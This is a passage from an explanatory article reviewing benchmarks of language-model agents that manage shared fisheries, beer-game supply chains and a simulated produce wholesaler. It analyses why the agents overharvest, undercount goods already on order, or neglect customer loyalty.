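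Two of the other three environments in BioBlue test homeostasis, which means keeping a quantity close to a target. The model eats potatoes to raise an internal level towards 100, while random changes push the level up or down. If the level is too high, the model can only wait. Both models largely succeeded with one target, including when they had to wait. With two independent targets, both models repeatedly let one level rise far above its target. In one GPT-4o mini run, one level was 5 above its target after step 8 and 10,984 above it after step 99, in which the model ate 325 potatoes.

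In the last environment, the model divides 10 units between two goals at each step. Each additional unit for a goal is worth less than the one before, so an even balance is best. Both models often gave everything to one goal. Claude 3.5 Haiku finished one run with 1,076 units for one goal and 154 for the other. A hint that balance would work better improved the results but did not prevent all such failures.

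In each of the logged runs, the agent continued a pattern of actions after it was no longer appropriate. The failures don't look like a general tendency to deplete, because GPT-4o mini ate too little in the potato field, where eating lowers the stock, and far too much in the homeostasis tasks, where eating raises it.

BioBlue also provides limited evidence. Pihlakas and Kuriakose chose runs that illustrate failures and did not report average scores, so it is unclear how often each failure occurred. They tested two small models released in 2024 and did most of the work during a nine-day hackathon in early 2025. Models have improved so much since then that the results are best treated as evidence about older models.

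### Five agents and one lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin et al., 2024) introduced GovSim, in which five copies of a language model share a resource for up to 12 months. In the fishing scenario, a lake holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, each agent privately chooses its catch, then learns what the others took and discusses it with them. The remaining fish double at the end of the month, up to the 100-ton limit. If fewer than 5 tons remain, the fishery collapses. GovSim uses the same arithmetic for a pasture shared by shepherds and a river polluted by factories.

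The group can take 50 tons a month, or 10 tons per agent, from a full lake indefinitely. If it takes 60 tons a month, the lake holds 80 tons the next month and 40 the month after, which is too little for another catch of 60.

Piatti and colleagues ran each of 15 models five times in each of the three settings. The best, GPT-4o, kept the resource going for the full 12 months in 53% of its runs, followed by Claude 3 Opus at 47% and GPT-4-turbo at 40%. Most of the others never did. In every run with Llama-3-70B, the agents used up all 100 units in the first month and divided them fairly evenly. They might do this if they treated the resource as something to share out once, though a race to harvest it could have the same result.

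Two reproductions largely supported the difference between strong and weak models. In *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) ran the fishery three times for each model and setting. Large models could sustain it without extra help, but small ones could not. In mixed groups, strong models led weaker ones to behave more like them. In the second reproduction, van Erven et al. (2025) found that models trained for reasoning did better than general-purpose models of similar size. Newer models also depended less on explicit statements of the limits.

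When Curvo and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini in the standard fishery, where agents share a lake, it was among the models that did poorly. The same model harvested too little when it had a potato field to itself. This suggests that the presence of other agents affects how the model manages a resource, though the comparison is loose because the growth rules and prompts also differ.

### Failed cooperation or a misjudged stock

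An agent benefits much less from leaving fish to regrow when it shares the lake. A sole owner who leaves a ton of fish in a half-empty lake has two tons the next month. In GovSim, a ton left in the lake also becomes two, but if the five agents share them equally, the agent that left it gets back only 0.4 tons. If it expects the others to empty the lake anyway, it expects to get nothing back. An agent may therefore take too much even if it understands perfectly how the stock regrows.

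Piatti and colleagues nevertheless attribute most of the collapses to poor reasoning about long-term effects. To test this, they gave each model four kinds of question outside the game, with 150 questions in each test. The results for the fishery include these:

| Model | Predicted next month's fish | Calculated the sustainable catch | Chose a sustainable catch | Runs sustained in the game, all settings |
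|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74% | 97% | 53% | 53% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 50% | 98% | 35% | 47% |
| Qwen-110B | 78% | 94% | 45% | 20% |
| GPT-3.5 | 68% | 61% | 1% | 0% |
| Llama-3-70B | 16% | 100% | 4% | 0% |

Llama-3-70B always calculated the sustainable catch correctly when told that everyone would take the same amount, but it chose a sustainable catch only 4% of the time. This difference doesn't establish that the model failed to act on what it knew, because the question about its choice described a lake with five fishermen without saying what the others would do. The model may have taken more than a sustainable share because it misjudged the fish stock or because of what it guessed the others would do. Its low score for predicting the next month's fish stock also suggests that its understanding was incomplete.

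The effect of the best-known fix in GovSim is ambiguous for the same reason. The fix uses universalization, the moral test of asking what would happen if everyone did the same. Piatti and colleagues added a sentence to each agent's memory that gave a catch threshold and warned that the resource would shrink if everyone took more. Groups then survived four months longer on average. The sentence gives agents a number they might have failed to work out, but it also encourages them to think as a group. In Moxnes's experiment, regrowth figures helped people who had no group to consider, so a number can help by itself, but how much it contributed in GovSim is unknown.

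Two other experiments point more clearly to cooperation. When Piatti and colleagues prevented the stronger models from talking to each other, overuse rose by 22%. Conversation did not change how fast the fish bred, although agents could use it to share calculations as well as to make agreements. They also added a newcomer told to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. With the same lake and model, the share of GPT-4o's runs that lasted 12 months fell from 53% to 33%.

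Researchers disagree about what causes these collapses. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), which studies agents with unequal power, attributes most of them to a failure to reason about the long term. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) treats overuse as a failure of coordination and introduces two reference points. In the first, a social planner manages the whole resource for the group, which shows whether sustainable use is possible. In the second, called open access, each user acts separately. If a group does worse than the planner but about as well as open access predicts, its members may understand the stock but not be cooperating. If it does worse than both, misjudgement of the stock becomes a more likely explanation.

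*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) describes perhaps the clearest case of agents that see the problem but don't agree on a remedy. Its five agents share a fishery and can write laws as short computer programs, which take effect if the group votes for them. In the harshest condition, the catch cannot support all five. The agents readily drafted laws that would have saved the group, including laws to remove members, but almost never passed them. Rejecting these laws was not necessarily a failure, since a group might have good reasons not to expel anyone.

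Newer work has not removed the confound. *Theory of Scene* (2026) uses a version of GovSim without the discussions or the universalization sentence. This makes each agent's choices easier to interpret, but the agents still share the resource. The studies also often use dated models. As recently as August 2026, *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) ran GovSim with GPT-4.1, its smaller version, Qwen-3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B, all far weaker than the best models of that time.

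### Depletion is only half of the error

A benchmark that only counts collapses can detect overharvesting but not underharvesting. In GovSim, a group that never caught a fish would have a perfect survival rate but score zero for efficiency, which compares the total catch with the 600 tons that the lake could have provided over the year. Piatti and colleagues found GPT-4-turbo overly cautious in some discussions, where it argued for catches below the sustainable limit. In one conversation between GPT-4 agents, an agent proposed a limit of 40 tons after the group had just caught 49, which the lake could replace in full. Catching 40 tons would leave 60, which would double to 120, but the lake can hold only 100.

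There is fairly strong evidence that people overuse resources of their own, at least when they inherit a depleted one. These experiments don't establish that language models are particularly prone to depleting resources. One small model overharvested when alone, another underharvested, and the experiments can't rule out a second explanation for the collapses in groups. There is better support for the concern that a model may not adjust its harvest as the stock changes, but the direct evidence comes from a few runs of old models.

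Hey and colleagues' fishery would make a good test for a single current model, because the best possible harvest is known exactly. The model should manage it twice, once from a full stock with a record of light harvests, and once from a depleted stock with a record of heavy ones. It would take too much both times if it neglects the stock in favour of the catch, whereas a tendency to continue the recorded level of harvesting would lead it to take too much from the depleted stock and too little from the full one.

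## Counting goods that are ordered but not yet delivered

Catching fish reduces a lake's stock immediately, but ordering goods doesn't increase a store's stock until they arrive, which may take weeks. In the meantime, a manager who forgets what is already on order may keep ordering for the same shortage.

### The beer game

Researchers study this mistake with the beer distribution game, a classroom exercise that dates from the 1960s. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week every player receives a delivery, ships what the customer below has ordered, records anything it can't ship as backlog, and places one order with the supplier above. Goods usually arrive about four weeks after they are ordered. Each week, a case in storage costs 0.50 and a case owed to a customer costs 1.00. Only the retailer sees what the public buys, and the players may not talk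 to each other.

In the classic version, the public buys four cases a week for four weeks and eight a week after that. Nothing else changes, yet orders swing for months, and the swings grow from the retailer to the factory. This growth is called the bullwhip effect. A common measure is the variance of a player's orders divided by the variance of customer demand, so a ratio above 1 means amplification. Strohhecker recounts that when Sterman ran the game as an experiment in 1989, the teams' costs averaged ten times the benchmark.

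### Sterman's ordering rule

Sterman found that a short rule described the players' orders:

O = max(0, expected demand + α(S* − S − β·SL))

O is the order, S is the stock on hand less any backlog, SL is the supply line and S* is the target. The player counts a share β of the supply line, from 0 for someone who ignores it to 1 for someone who counts all of it. The player orders enough to replace expected sales, then corrects for the gap between S* and S + βSL, trying to close a share α of that gap at once.

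Suppose two retailers have a supplier that always delivers in full, four weeks after the order. Both expect next week's sales to equal this week's, both try to close the whole gap at once (α = 1), and both want 12 cases on the shelf. The retailer with β = 1 also wants three weeks of sales on the way, so S* is 12 + 3 × expected demand. The retailer with β = 0 simply sets S* at 12. In week 1, sales rise from 4 to 8. The table gives the stock after each week's sales, with backlog as a negative number:

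| Week | Stock, β = 1 | Order, β = 1 | Stock, β = 0 | Order, β = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 4 | 12 | 4 |
| 1 | 8 | 24 | 8 | 12 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 20 |
| 4 | −4 | 8 | −4 | 24 |
| 5 | 12 | 8 | 0 | 20 |
| 6 | 12 | 8 | 8 | 12 |
| 7 | 12 | 8 | 20 | 0 |
| 10 | 12 | 8 | 52 | 0 |
| 15 | 12 | 8 | 12 | 8 |

In week 1, the retailer who counts the supply line has 8 cases on the shelf and 12 on the way, against a target of 36. This retailer orders 24 cases, 8 to cover a week's sales and 16 to close the gap. The other retailer, who counts only the cases on the shelf, sees the shelf emptying for three more weeks and orders for the same shortage each time. By the end of week 6, this second retailer has ordered 104 cases, while customers have bought 48. The second retailer's stock peaks at 52 cases in week 10. This retailer orders nothing for eight weeks, starts again too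 late, and owes customers 12 cases by week 18. At the beer game's prices, the first 15 weeks cost the first retailer 76 and the second 162.

For the first four weeks the two retailers have the same stock on their shelves, and the largest order from each is 24 cases. An observer could identify the mistake only by comparing each order with the goods already on the way. The mistake is even harder for the wholesaler to spot, because it receives orders for 12, 16, 20 and 24 cases and may reasonably conclude that demand for beer is rising fast.

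*How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (Joo, Cheon and Lee, 2026) gives Sterman's average estimates for people. The players closed about a quarter of the gap each week (α = 0.26) and ignored about two-thirds of the supply line (β = 0.34). Correcting slowly reduced the harm from ignoring orders on the way. If the retailer with β = 0 closed only a quarter of the gap each week, the stock in the example would peak at about 18 cases instead of 52.

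### Inventory position and the base-stock policy

The inventory position is stock on hand, minus backlog, plus the supply line. A base-stock policy, also known as an order-up-to policy, brings the inventory position back to a fixed target each period. The target covers the demand expected before today's order arrives, plus a safety stock. In Joo and colleagues' supply chain, customers buy four units a day on average and an order takes four days to arrive, so the retailer's target is 16 units plus a safety stock of 4.

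A delivery moves goods from the supply line to the shelf without changing the inventory position, so under this policy sales affect the order but deliveries don't. If customers buy five units, the manager orders five, so orders match demand and the bullwhip ratio stays close to 1. Orders can still swing if the manager revises the target. The careful retailer in the example ordered 24 cases because sales had risen and the supply line had to grow with them, so some amplification results from sensible forecasting.

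This is why Croson and Donohue's 2006 experiment was a useful test. Earlier work had traced the bullwhip effect to forecasting, batch ordering, rationing by suppliers and price changes. Croson and Donohue removed all four of these business causes. Their players knew that demand was equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 8, so they had no reason to revise a target. The bullwhip effect remained, and Croson and Donohue attributed part of it to players who did not fully count the supply line.

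### How much of the supply line agents count

Studies of language models in this game report biased ordering, large differences between identical runs, and behaviour that resembles people's. None of these findings implies the others.

*Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (Jiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for a biased rule. Jiang, Hong and colleagues gave Croson and Donohue's version of the game to DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. For each model family, they ran 32 games of 20 periods in each of six arrangements, with and without a view of the other companies' stocks. They estimated how strongly each agent's orders responded to stock on hand and to the supply line. An agent that counts the supply line fully should cut its order by the same amount for a unit in either place. In all 24 set-ups, the agents responded less to units in the supply line than to units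 in stock, with p-values below 0.001.

Better models lowered costs but did not remove the bias. Without shared information, the average cost was 751 for a chain of DeepSeek-V3 agents and 487 for a chain of DeepSeek-R1 agents. It was 642 for GPT-4.1 and 567 for GPT-5. When a stronger model ran any one company above the retailer and weaker models ran the rest, that company's cost fell but the chain's total cost rose.

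These results show that the agents undercount, but not by how much, because Jiang and colleagues report p-values but no estimate of β. By the same test, two conventional reinforcement learning systems trained to maximise profit in the game also undercounted. Either these systems had learned a poor policy or a fairly good policy can include some undercounting, so the test alone can't show that undercounting substantially reduces profit.

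Joo and colleagues supply the missing estimates, using much newer models. They put an import port in the chain and ran each model on ten sequences of demand for 40 simulated days, with reasoning effort set to low. Every morning each agent received a prompt listing its stock, backlog and supply line, so it did not have to remember what it had ordered. The table compares the models with a base-stock policy and with Sterman's rule at its human settings. Ranges cover the four companies in a chain.

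| Who places the orders | Share of supply line counted | Share of a stock gap closed per day | Cost over 40 days, port open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base-stock policy | 100% | 100% | 593 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 69–90% | 13–28% | 618 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 47–80% | 14–25% | 686 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52–84% | 18–25% | 852 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | at most 27% | 6–8% | 1,051 |
| Sterman's rule for people | 34% | 26% | 1,284 |

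Three of the models count more of the supply line than Sterman's players did, and Sonnet counts less. At two of its four companies, Sonnet ordered slightly more when more goods were on the way. The comparison with people is loose because Joo and colleagues' estimates also account for each agent's tendency to repeat its previous order. Sonnet's percentages are particularly uncertain because each is one very small number divided by another.

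Undercounting explains less of the cost than the table might suggest. Opus and Sol counted similar shares of the supply line, yet Opus had much higher costs. Both Claude models had high costs mainly because they held too much stock. None of the four models produced a bullwhip effect while the port stayed open. Their average ratios were below 1 at every company, whereas Sterman's rule gave ratios from 0.75 at the retailer to 3.76 at the factory. Sonnet's bias was probably hidden by its slow corrections, as the retailer's would be in the example.

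### What a typhoon warning brought out

The bias mattered more when Joo and colleagues disturbed the chain. On day 11 every company learned of a 50% chance that a typhoon would close the port for three days from day 17. A second warning on day 15 changed the chance to 70% or 30%. Only the importer received its goods through the port, and an order had to leave by day 12 to arrive before the closure. The best simple response was for the importer to add half the expected shortage to its target. This reduced a base-stock chain's cost by an average of 8 units per run.

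The same warnings raised the cost of every language model chain, by 17 for Terra, 26 for Sol, 62 for Opus and 169 for Sonnet. The increases for Terra and Sol could be due to chance, but Opus and Sonnet did worse with the warnings in all ten demand sequences. Most of the agents stocked up even at the retailer and the wholesaler, which took stock away from the importer just before it was needed.

Sonnet's losses seem to come from neglecting goods it had already ordered. While the port was closed, its importer ordered about 2.2 units a day more than its stock and incoming orders would explain. Those goods could not arrive until the port reopened, and the port then released at most five units a day against average demand of four, so the extra orders only lengthened the queue. The other three chains ordered less during this closure than they had during an unannounced one. Base-stock chains that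 stocked up as much as Sonnet before the closure lost only a fraction as much, so Sonnet's early stocking up does not account for its loss.

This correlation covers only four models, though, and depends largely on one of them, Sonnet. Sonnet also corrected its stock more slowly than the others, and its wholesaler depleted the importer's stock by ordering heavily. Joo and colleagues propose testing the link directly by printing the inventory position in the prompt and seeing whether the losses shrink. Counting every undelivered order can also be a mistake, since an agent that treats shipments stuck at a blocked port as available stock will order too little.

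### Swings with other causes

A large bullwhip ratio is not enough to tell how much of the supply line an agent counts. In *MANGO Arena* (Amar, 2026), DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GLM 5.3 Flash and GPT-6 Luna ran a four-company chain for 12 periods. All three amplified demand, with average ratios of 7 to 25 at the retailer and 13 to 179 at the far end of the chain. A typical retailer run by Luna ordered 0, 18, 18, 18, 12, 0, 0, 24, 24, 0, 12, 0. The agents seem to have known about the supply line, because their explanations mentioned incoming shipments as well as current stock. They let the stock run down and then reordered in bulk, although a large order was no cheaper per unit than a small one.

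Amar's base-stock policy also amplified demand, by about 6 times at the retailer and 41 times at the supplier. It counted every unit ordered but not yet delivered, but it kept revising its forecast, and each revision changed the target stock level.

*AIM-Bench* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested five older models on several inventory problems, including the beer game. It uses β for the bullwhip ratio itself, calculated from standard deviations at neighbouring companies, so its figures are not estimates of Sterman's β. All five models amplified swings in demand, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the highest ratios, 19 and 29. DeepSeek-V3 had the lowest average cost per period (14.7), followed by GPT-4o (15.1), GPT-4.1 (20.7), Qwen-2.5-72B (21.3) and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (30.4). Zhao and colleagues attribute the swings to overestimated demand and do not report how many games each figure is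 based on.

When the agents could see their partners' information, Qwen's ratios fell from 14 and 23 to 4 and 11. GPT-4o's fell almost to zero, apparently because it started copying its partners' actions. A ratio near zero doesn't necessarily mean that an agent managed its stock well, because an agent that ordered four cases every week would score exactly zero whatever happened to its stock.

### The same game, thirty times

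A model can also play the same game well on one occasion and badly on the next. Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, ran the classic 25-week game 30 times for each of three models, with the same demand and prompts every time:

| Model | Average cost | Standard deviation | Highest cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 406 | 2,847 |
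| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 1,772 | 8,644 |
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | 4,026 | 2,103 | 8,912 |

Demand was held at four cases a week throughout to rule it out as a cause. Orders still differed between runs, a little at the retailer and more at each company above it, and the differences grew as the weeks passed. An early order that is slightly too large alters the stocks and supply line that every later decision depends on.

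Long and colleagues' mathematical model makes clear that this can happen without any undercounting. Every manager in the model counts the whole supply line. The target is θ times a forecast, and the forecast gives a weight λ to the latest order received. Random variation in one manager's orders then grows at each step up the chain. The growth factor for its variance is at least

Γ = 1 + 2θλ + 2θ²λ²/(2 − λ)

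If the target is three weeks of forecast demand and the forecast gives the latest order a weight of 0.2, Γ is 2.6. Three steps, from retailer to factory, multiply the variance by about 18. An agent with a β of 1 could therefore still run an unstable chain, simply because it places different orders when it is in the same position.

Majority voting did not help. Long and colleagues drew 10 and then 100 answers for each decision and used the most common one, but some runs were still costly. They conclude that the models lack a stable ordering policy and suggest that neglecting the supply line is one of their faults, though they did not estimate β. A vote among 100 answers should usually give the same result each time, so its failure to help suggests that the models were often almost evenly split between different orders. Spending caps and further training on the game both narrowed the spread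 between runs.

Comparisons with people depend on whether one uses the mean or the median. Long and colleagues report that GPT-5 mini's costs in a 20-week version of the game were 33% lower than the mean for student teams (2,142 against 3,207). But a few games with very high costs raised the students' mean. The median of the 11 teams they counted was 1,735, so GPT-5 mini did worse than a typical team, as did Llama 4 Maverick at 2,080. A small Qwen model, at 728, beat all but one of the 11 teams. Long and colleagues had already excluded a twelfth team, whose costs reached 208,920.

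Amar found even larger differences between identical runs. In games with a fire at the supplier's plant, GPT-6 Luna faced the same three demand sequences twice. On one sequence, the supplier's bullwhip ratio was 8 the first time and 134 the second. The fire seemed to make the factory's swings about six times as large in one set of games but hardly seemed to change them in the other. Some of the apparent misbehaviour in the first round came from failed calls to the models, which the software recorded as decisions to order nothing. For DeepSeek, 22 of 288 calls failed.

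### Human-like behaviour and the prompt

If a prompt asks a model to play like a nervous manager, nervous orders are evidence that it can follow instructions, but weak evidence of how it would run a warehouse. Most of these studies tried to avoid this problem. Jiang and colleagues used no personas, and Joo and colleagues never mentioned the beer game, in case the models recalled how people usually play it. Long and colleagues' prompt did name the game. Zhao and colleagues gave their agents a memory of past moves to make them behave more like people, although a record of past orders is useful to any manager. None of these studies compares a neutral prompt with one that asks for human-like play, so it is unknown how much asking for it changes the orders.

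Jiang and colleagues conclude that their agents were self-interested because the agents cut their own costs at the chain's expense, but the prompt may have led them to do so. In the condition without shared information, it told each agent to decide "solely based on your own current state and local information" and to minimise cost. Joo and colleagues instead asked for the lowest cost for the whole chain. Agents undercounted under both instructions, so the undercounting is unlikely to be a side effect of selfish goals.

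Agents do not reliably reproduce human results when nobody asks them to. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhao, 2025) had 11 older models repeat Croson and Donohue's experiment, in which sharing stock information had steadied people's orders. Only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini showed the same effect at the paper's threshold of p < 0.01, but the original human result, at p = 0.028, would not have passed either. Jiang and colleagues used the usual threshold of 0.05 and found the effect in all four of their single-model teams.

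People's orders also varied more. In two recent repetitions of the experiment without shared information, the median variance of people's orders was 20 and 31, compared with 12 to 23 for Jiang and colleagues' four models. The mean variance was 8,434 and 1,148 for people, compared with 29 to 58 for the models, because a few people placed enormous orders.

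## Losses that the daily figures do not show

An importer can look up a forgotten order, but a business has no list of the sales it loses by running short. A shopper may find an empty shelf and leave, or a restaurant may start to buy some of its vegetables elsewhere. In both cases the daily figures can look normal, or even improve, while the business shrinks.

### Sales that an empty shelf hides

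A sales record shows the smaller of what shoppers wanted and what the shop had in stock. When the shop sells out, the manager knows that shoppers wanted at least the amount sold, but not how much more. Statisticians call such demand censored.

Ignoring this can start a decline that feeds itself. Suppose shoppers want 80 kg of lettuce on quiet days and 120 kg on busy days, and the two alternate. Unsold lettuce spoils overnight. The manager begins by stocking 100 kg a day, which is the true average, and every two days resets the amount to the average of the last two days' sales:

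| Days | Stocked each day (kg) | Sold, quiet day | Sold, busy day | Average sold | Unmet demand, busy day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 100 | 80 | 100 | 90 | 20 |
| 3–4 | 90 | 80 | 90 | 85 | 30 |
| 5–6 | 85 | 80 | 85 | 82.5 | 35 |
| 7–8 | 82.5 | 80 | 82.5 | 81.25 | 37.5 |

The stock falls towards 80 kg a day, a level at which the shop misses a fifth of all demand, although shoppers want the same amount throughout. Yet the forecast seems to improve, because it exceeds average sales by 10 kg in the first two days but by little more than 1 kg on days 7 and 8.

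A manager who knows how long the shelf stood empty can correct for this. For a shop that opens 16 hours a day, Bansal and colleagues use this estimate:

demand = amount sold × 16 / (16 − hours out of stock)

If the shop sold 9,000 g on a day when the shelf was empty for 8 hours, demand was probably about 18,000 g. The formula assumes that shoppers arrive evenly through the day, so its estimate will still be too low if the shelf empties at noon and most people shop after work. If the shelf was empty all day, the formula gives zero divided by zero, which is undefined. That is reasonable, because sales on such a day provide no information about demand.

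SMB Bench's database records the hours that each shelf stood empty, so a buyer can make the correction, and the Fixed Buying Rule does. The 16 tested models could see the same records, but their instructions did not include the formula. (Bansal and colleagues gave it only to an open model that they trained later.)

### Customer loyalty as a stock

The wholesaler in SMB Bench also supplies six restaurants and caterers, known as accounts. In some versions of the business, an account that receives less than it ordered will order less in future. If deliveries fall 10% short for three weeks, the account's volume falls by two-thirds.

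An account's daily order can serve as a measure of its loyalty, L. If every short delivery removes the same fraction of the loyalty that remains, that fraction has to be about 5.1% a day, because 0.949 multiplied by itself 21 times is about one-third:

L(t+1) = 0.949 · L(t)

The even daily rate is a simplification, but it is enough to show what a buyer would see. This account starts out ordering 100 kg a day and always receives 90% of its order:

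| Day | Ordered (kg) | Delivered | Short | Below original order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 90 | 10 | 0 |
| 8 | 69 | 62 | 7 | 31 |
| 15 | 48 | 43 | 5 | 52 |
| 22 | 33 | 30 | 3 | 67 |

The buyer's service record stays at 90% and the shortfall in kilograms falls by two-thirds, so a dashboard that tracked shortfalls would show steady improvement. Over the first 21 days, the account receives 131 kg less than it ordered. It also orders 792 kg less than it otherwise would have, which no shortfall report includes. If the buyer kept purchasing the same quantity, the shortages would soon end, because the account's orders would have shrunk to fit the supply.

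The buyer can prevent the loss with shortfall cover, a standing instruction to buy whatever is missing at the local market at 6 a.m. for about 2.54 times the wholesale price. Suppose lettuce costs $1.00 a kilogram wholesale and the account pays $1.50. Covering a 10 kg shortfall costs $25.40 and brings in $15.00, a loss of $10.40. Leaving the account short costs only $0.75, which is 5% of the missing value, in compensation. Cover therefore looks $9.65 worse in that day's figures.

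Unless something restores the account's loyalty, the short delivery also removes 5.1 kg from every later order. At a margin of 50 cents a kilogram, that is about $2.55 a day, so the cover has paid for itself after four days. If accounts don't react to short deliveries, the same purchase never pays for itself. A buyer cannot tell on the first morning which case applies, and in both cases the daily figures make cover look like a bad purchase.

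### Ninety days on the buying desk

SMB Bench simulates six businesses, each in a normal, a customer-loss and a supplier-shock quarter. Accounts react to short deliveries in customer-loss and supplier-shock quarters, but not in normal ones. In supplier-shock quarters, the cheapest supplier also becomes much more likely to deliver late or cancel orders placed from day 21 onwards. Bansal and colleagues group the customer-loss and supplier-shock versions as changed quarters. They ran each of 16 models three times on each of the 18 tasks and obtained 859 valid results.

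The benchmark includes only hidden losses large enough to matter. A buyer who ignored the accounts' reactions lost a median of 1.9% of sales, and one who ignored the supplier shock lost 3.2%, in a business where a competent buyer's profit is about 3% of sales. Four other candidate problems did too little damage to be included. One of them, walk-in shoppers' reactions to empty shelves, cost 0.06% of sales. The benchmark can therefore test how models handle expensive slow losses, but it can't show how often real businesses have them.

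None of the three models that beat the Fixed Buying Rule on average did so reliably in every run, and all 16 finished at least $3,000 a quarter behind the Scripted Expert Buyer. The table gives average profits in dollars for ten of the models, along with the share of account products under cover in customer-loss quarters:

| Buyer | All quarters | Normal | Changed | Covered, day 14 | Covered, day 88 |
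|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 7,749 | 10,145 | 6,551 | 94% | 96% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 7,703 | 9,346 | 6,881 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 7,275 | 12,545 | 4,640 | 30% | 55% |
| Fixed Buying Rule | 6,412 | 10,051 | 4,592 | – | – |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 5,404 | 10,331 | 2,941 | 52% | 61% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1,501 | 4,597 | −46 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 907 | 9,401 | −3,340 | 0% | 12% |
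| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | −3,036 | 7,745 | −8,426 | 0% | 6% |
| Grok 4.7 | −4,722 | 5,711 | −9,939 | 4% | 2% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | −8,291 | 2,701 | −13,786 | 3% | 1% |
| GPT-6 Luna | −8,667 | −117 | −12,942 | 9% | 6% |

Comparing normal and changed quarters helps separate general weakness from slow losses. In normal quarters, Opus 5.5 finished only $650 behind the fixed rule, so it can evidently run a produce desk. In changed quarters, where short deliveries had lasting effects, it finished $7,932 behind. DeepSeek's deficit was $2,306 in normal quarters and $13,018 in changed ones. Both models left nearly all their accounts exposed.

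Gemini 4 Argon scored poorly for a different reason. It protected every account, and its deficit was about as large in normal quarters ($5,454) as in changed ones ($4,638). One cause was that Argon kept trying to rewrite its whole notebook at once, and the notebook rejects any note longer than 4,000 bytes. In 15 of its 54 runs, Argon went at least 40 days in a row without saving a note, and those runs scored far below its average. GPT-6 Luna had both problems, falling $10,168 behind in normal quarters and a further $7,366 behind in changed ones.

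However, this comparison cannot show whether a model neglected its customers. In the changed quarters, customers react to every short delivery, so a model that runs short because of careless arithmetic also loses more, even if it was willing to protect them. We need to look at what the model bought and when it changed its purchases to tell whether it neglected them.

### Buying less than the forecast

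Bansal and colleagues examined nine of the models more closely, in 485 runs. All nine bought 5% to 42% less produce by weight than the fixed rule. Runs that bought less also earned less, both across models and within each model.

In 107 of the 136 cases (79%) where a model wrote down a numerical forecast for a product, it stocked less than 60% of that forecast, so underestimating demand, the lettuce manager's mistake, does not alone explain the low purchases. GPT-6 Astra, the most profitable model, noted that broccoli had been out of stock for seven days in a row and planned a modest increase. It kept ordering well below what suppliers offered, and broccoli was out of stock on nine of the next ten days.

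A buyer might have good reason to stock less than the forecast, because produce spoils. To check whether such caution was justified, Bansal and colleagues took 50 cases in which Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol had a product out of stock for at least a quarter of a week's opening hours and had written that it needed more. The models raised their orders in only eight of these cases. The researchers then replayed the episodes with the orders that the models had written were needed, and the quarter's result improved by 1.3% to 2.7% of sales, which is large for a business with a 3% margin.

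The replays cover only two models, and written forecasts were so rare that the 136 cases may not be typical. Still, the agents in these cases wrote down figures higher than recorded sales and then ignored them, so they had not merely mistaken sales for demand. The audit doesn't establish why they held back, though it may matter that spoiled produce appears in the accounts while a disappointed shopper does not.

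Language models have no general tendency to hold too little stock. In Joo and colleagues' supply chain, where goods did not spoil, both Claude models lost money by holding too much.

### Tracing smaller orders to short deliveries

The nine models ran 323 quarters in which accounts reacted to short deliveries. In 69 of them (21.4%), the agent wrote that its own short deliveries had caused orders to fall. In 12 of those 69 (3.7% of all 323), it also extended cover to all six accounts within three mornings of writing this.

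Some of the agents that missed the link between short deliveries and lower later orders had looked for it and drawn the wrong conclusion. Grok 4.7 reviewed eight days of history in one business, found no sign of the link, and decided to leave cover off until it saw evidence. It made the same decision in the normal version, where this did no harm, and in the customer-loss version, where its exposed accounts fell to between 11% and 20% of their full volume. In the customer-loss version, its notes on day 89 still listed the customers' sensitivity as unverified.

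Waiting for evidence is usually sensible, but here it meant waiting for the damage, because a decline in orders stands out from ordinary daily variation only after the account has lost much of its volume. Even then, other explanations fit the decline. On day 33 of one quarter, Claude Opus 5.5 attributed falling orders to outside demand. It turned cover on more than five weeks later, on day 71.

One Gemini 4 Argon run learned the effect of leaving accounts exposed with smaller losses. It covered two accounts on day 2 and left four exposed. On day 10 it compared them and saw that orders from the covered accounts had not fallen, while orders from the exposed accounts had roughly halved. It covered the other four that morning. Because the two groups were similar customers compared over the same eight days, outside demand is unlikely to explain the difference.

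The 3.7% figure understates how well the models protected their customers. It excludes cover that an agent set up on the first two mornings, and an agent that covers everyone from the start has no short deliveries to learn from. The Scripted Expert Buyer would never count as a success on this measure, because it covers every account on day 0. Grok also wrote 26 of the 69 diagnoses and acted promptly on none of them. The other eight models acted promptly on only 12 of their 43.

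By day 14 of the customer-loss quarters, both Gemini models in the table had covered everything and GPT-6 Astra had covered 94%, so these three models did not neglect customers in the sense of leaving them exposed. But the Gemini models had also covered everything by day 14 of the normal quarters, where cover had no lasting benefit. They seem to have taken a sensible precaution everywhere rather than detected a loss. Astra had covered less, 78%, on day 14 of the normal quarters. Since the two versions look identical on the first day, this difference may be due to something Astra learned in the first two weeks, or to chance.

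This kind of precaution need not cost much. Gemini 4 Carbon covered everything in normal quarters and earned only $705 less than the fixed rule. A buyer that rarely runs short seldom has to pay the market price. Carbon kept loyalty full without needing to measure it, which is a good way to manage a stock that is hard to observe.

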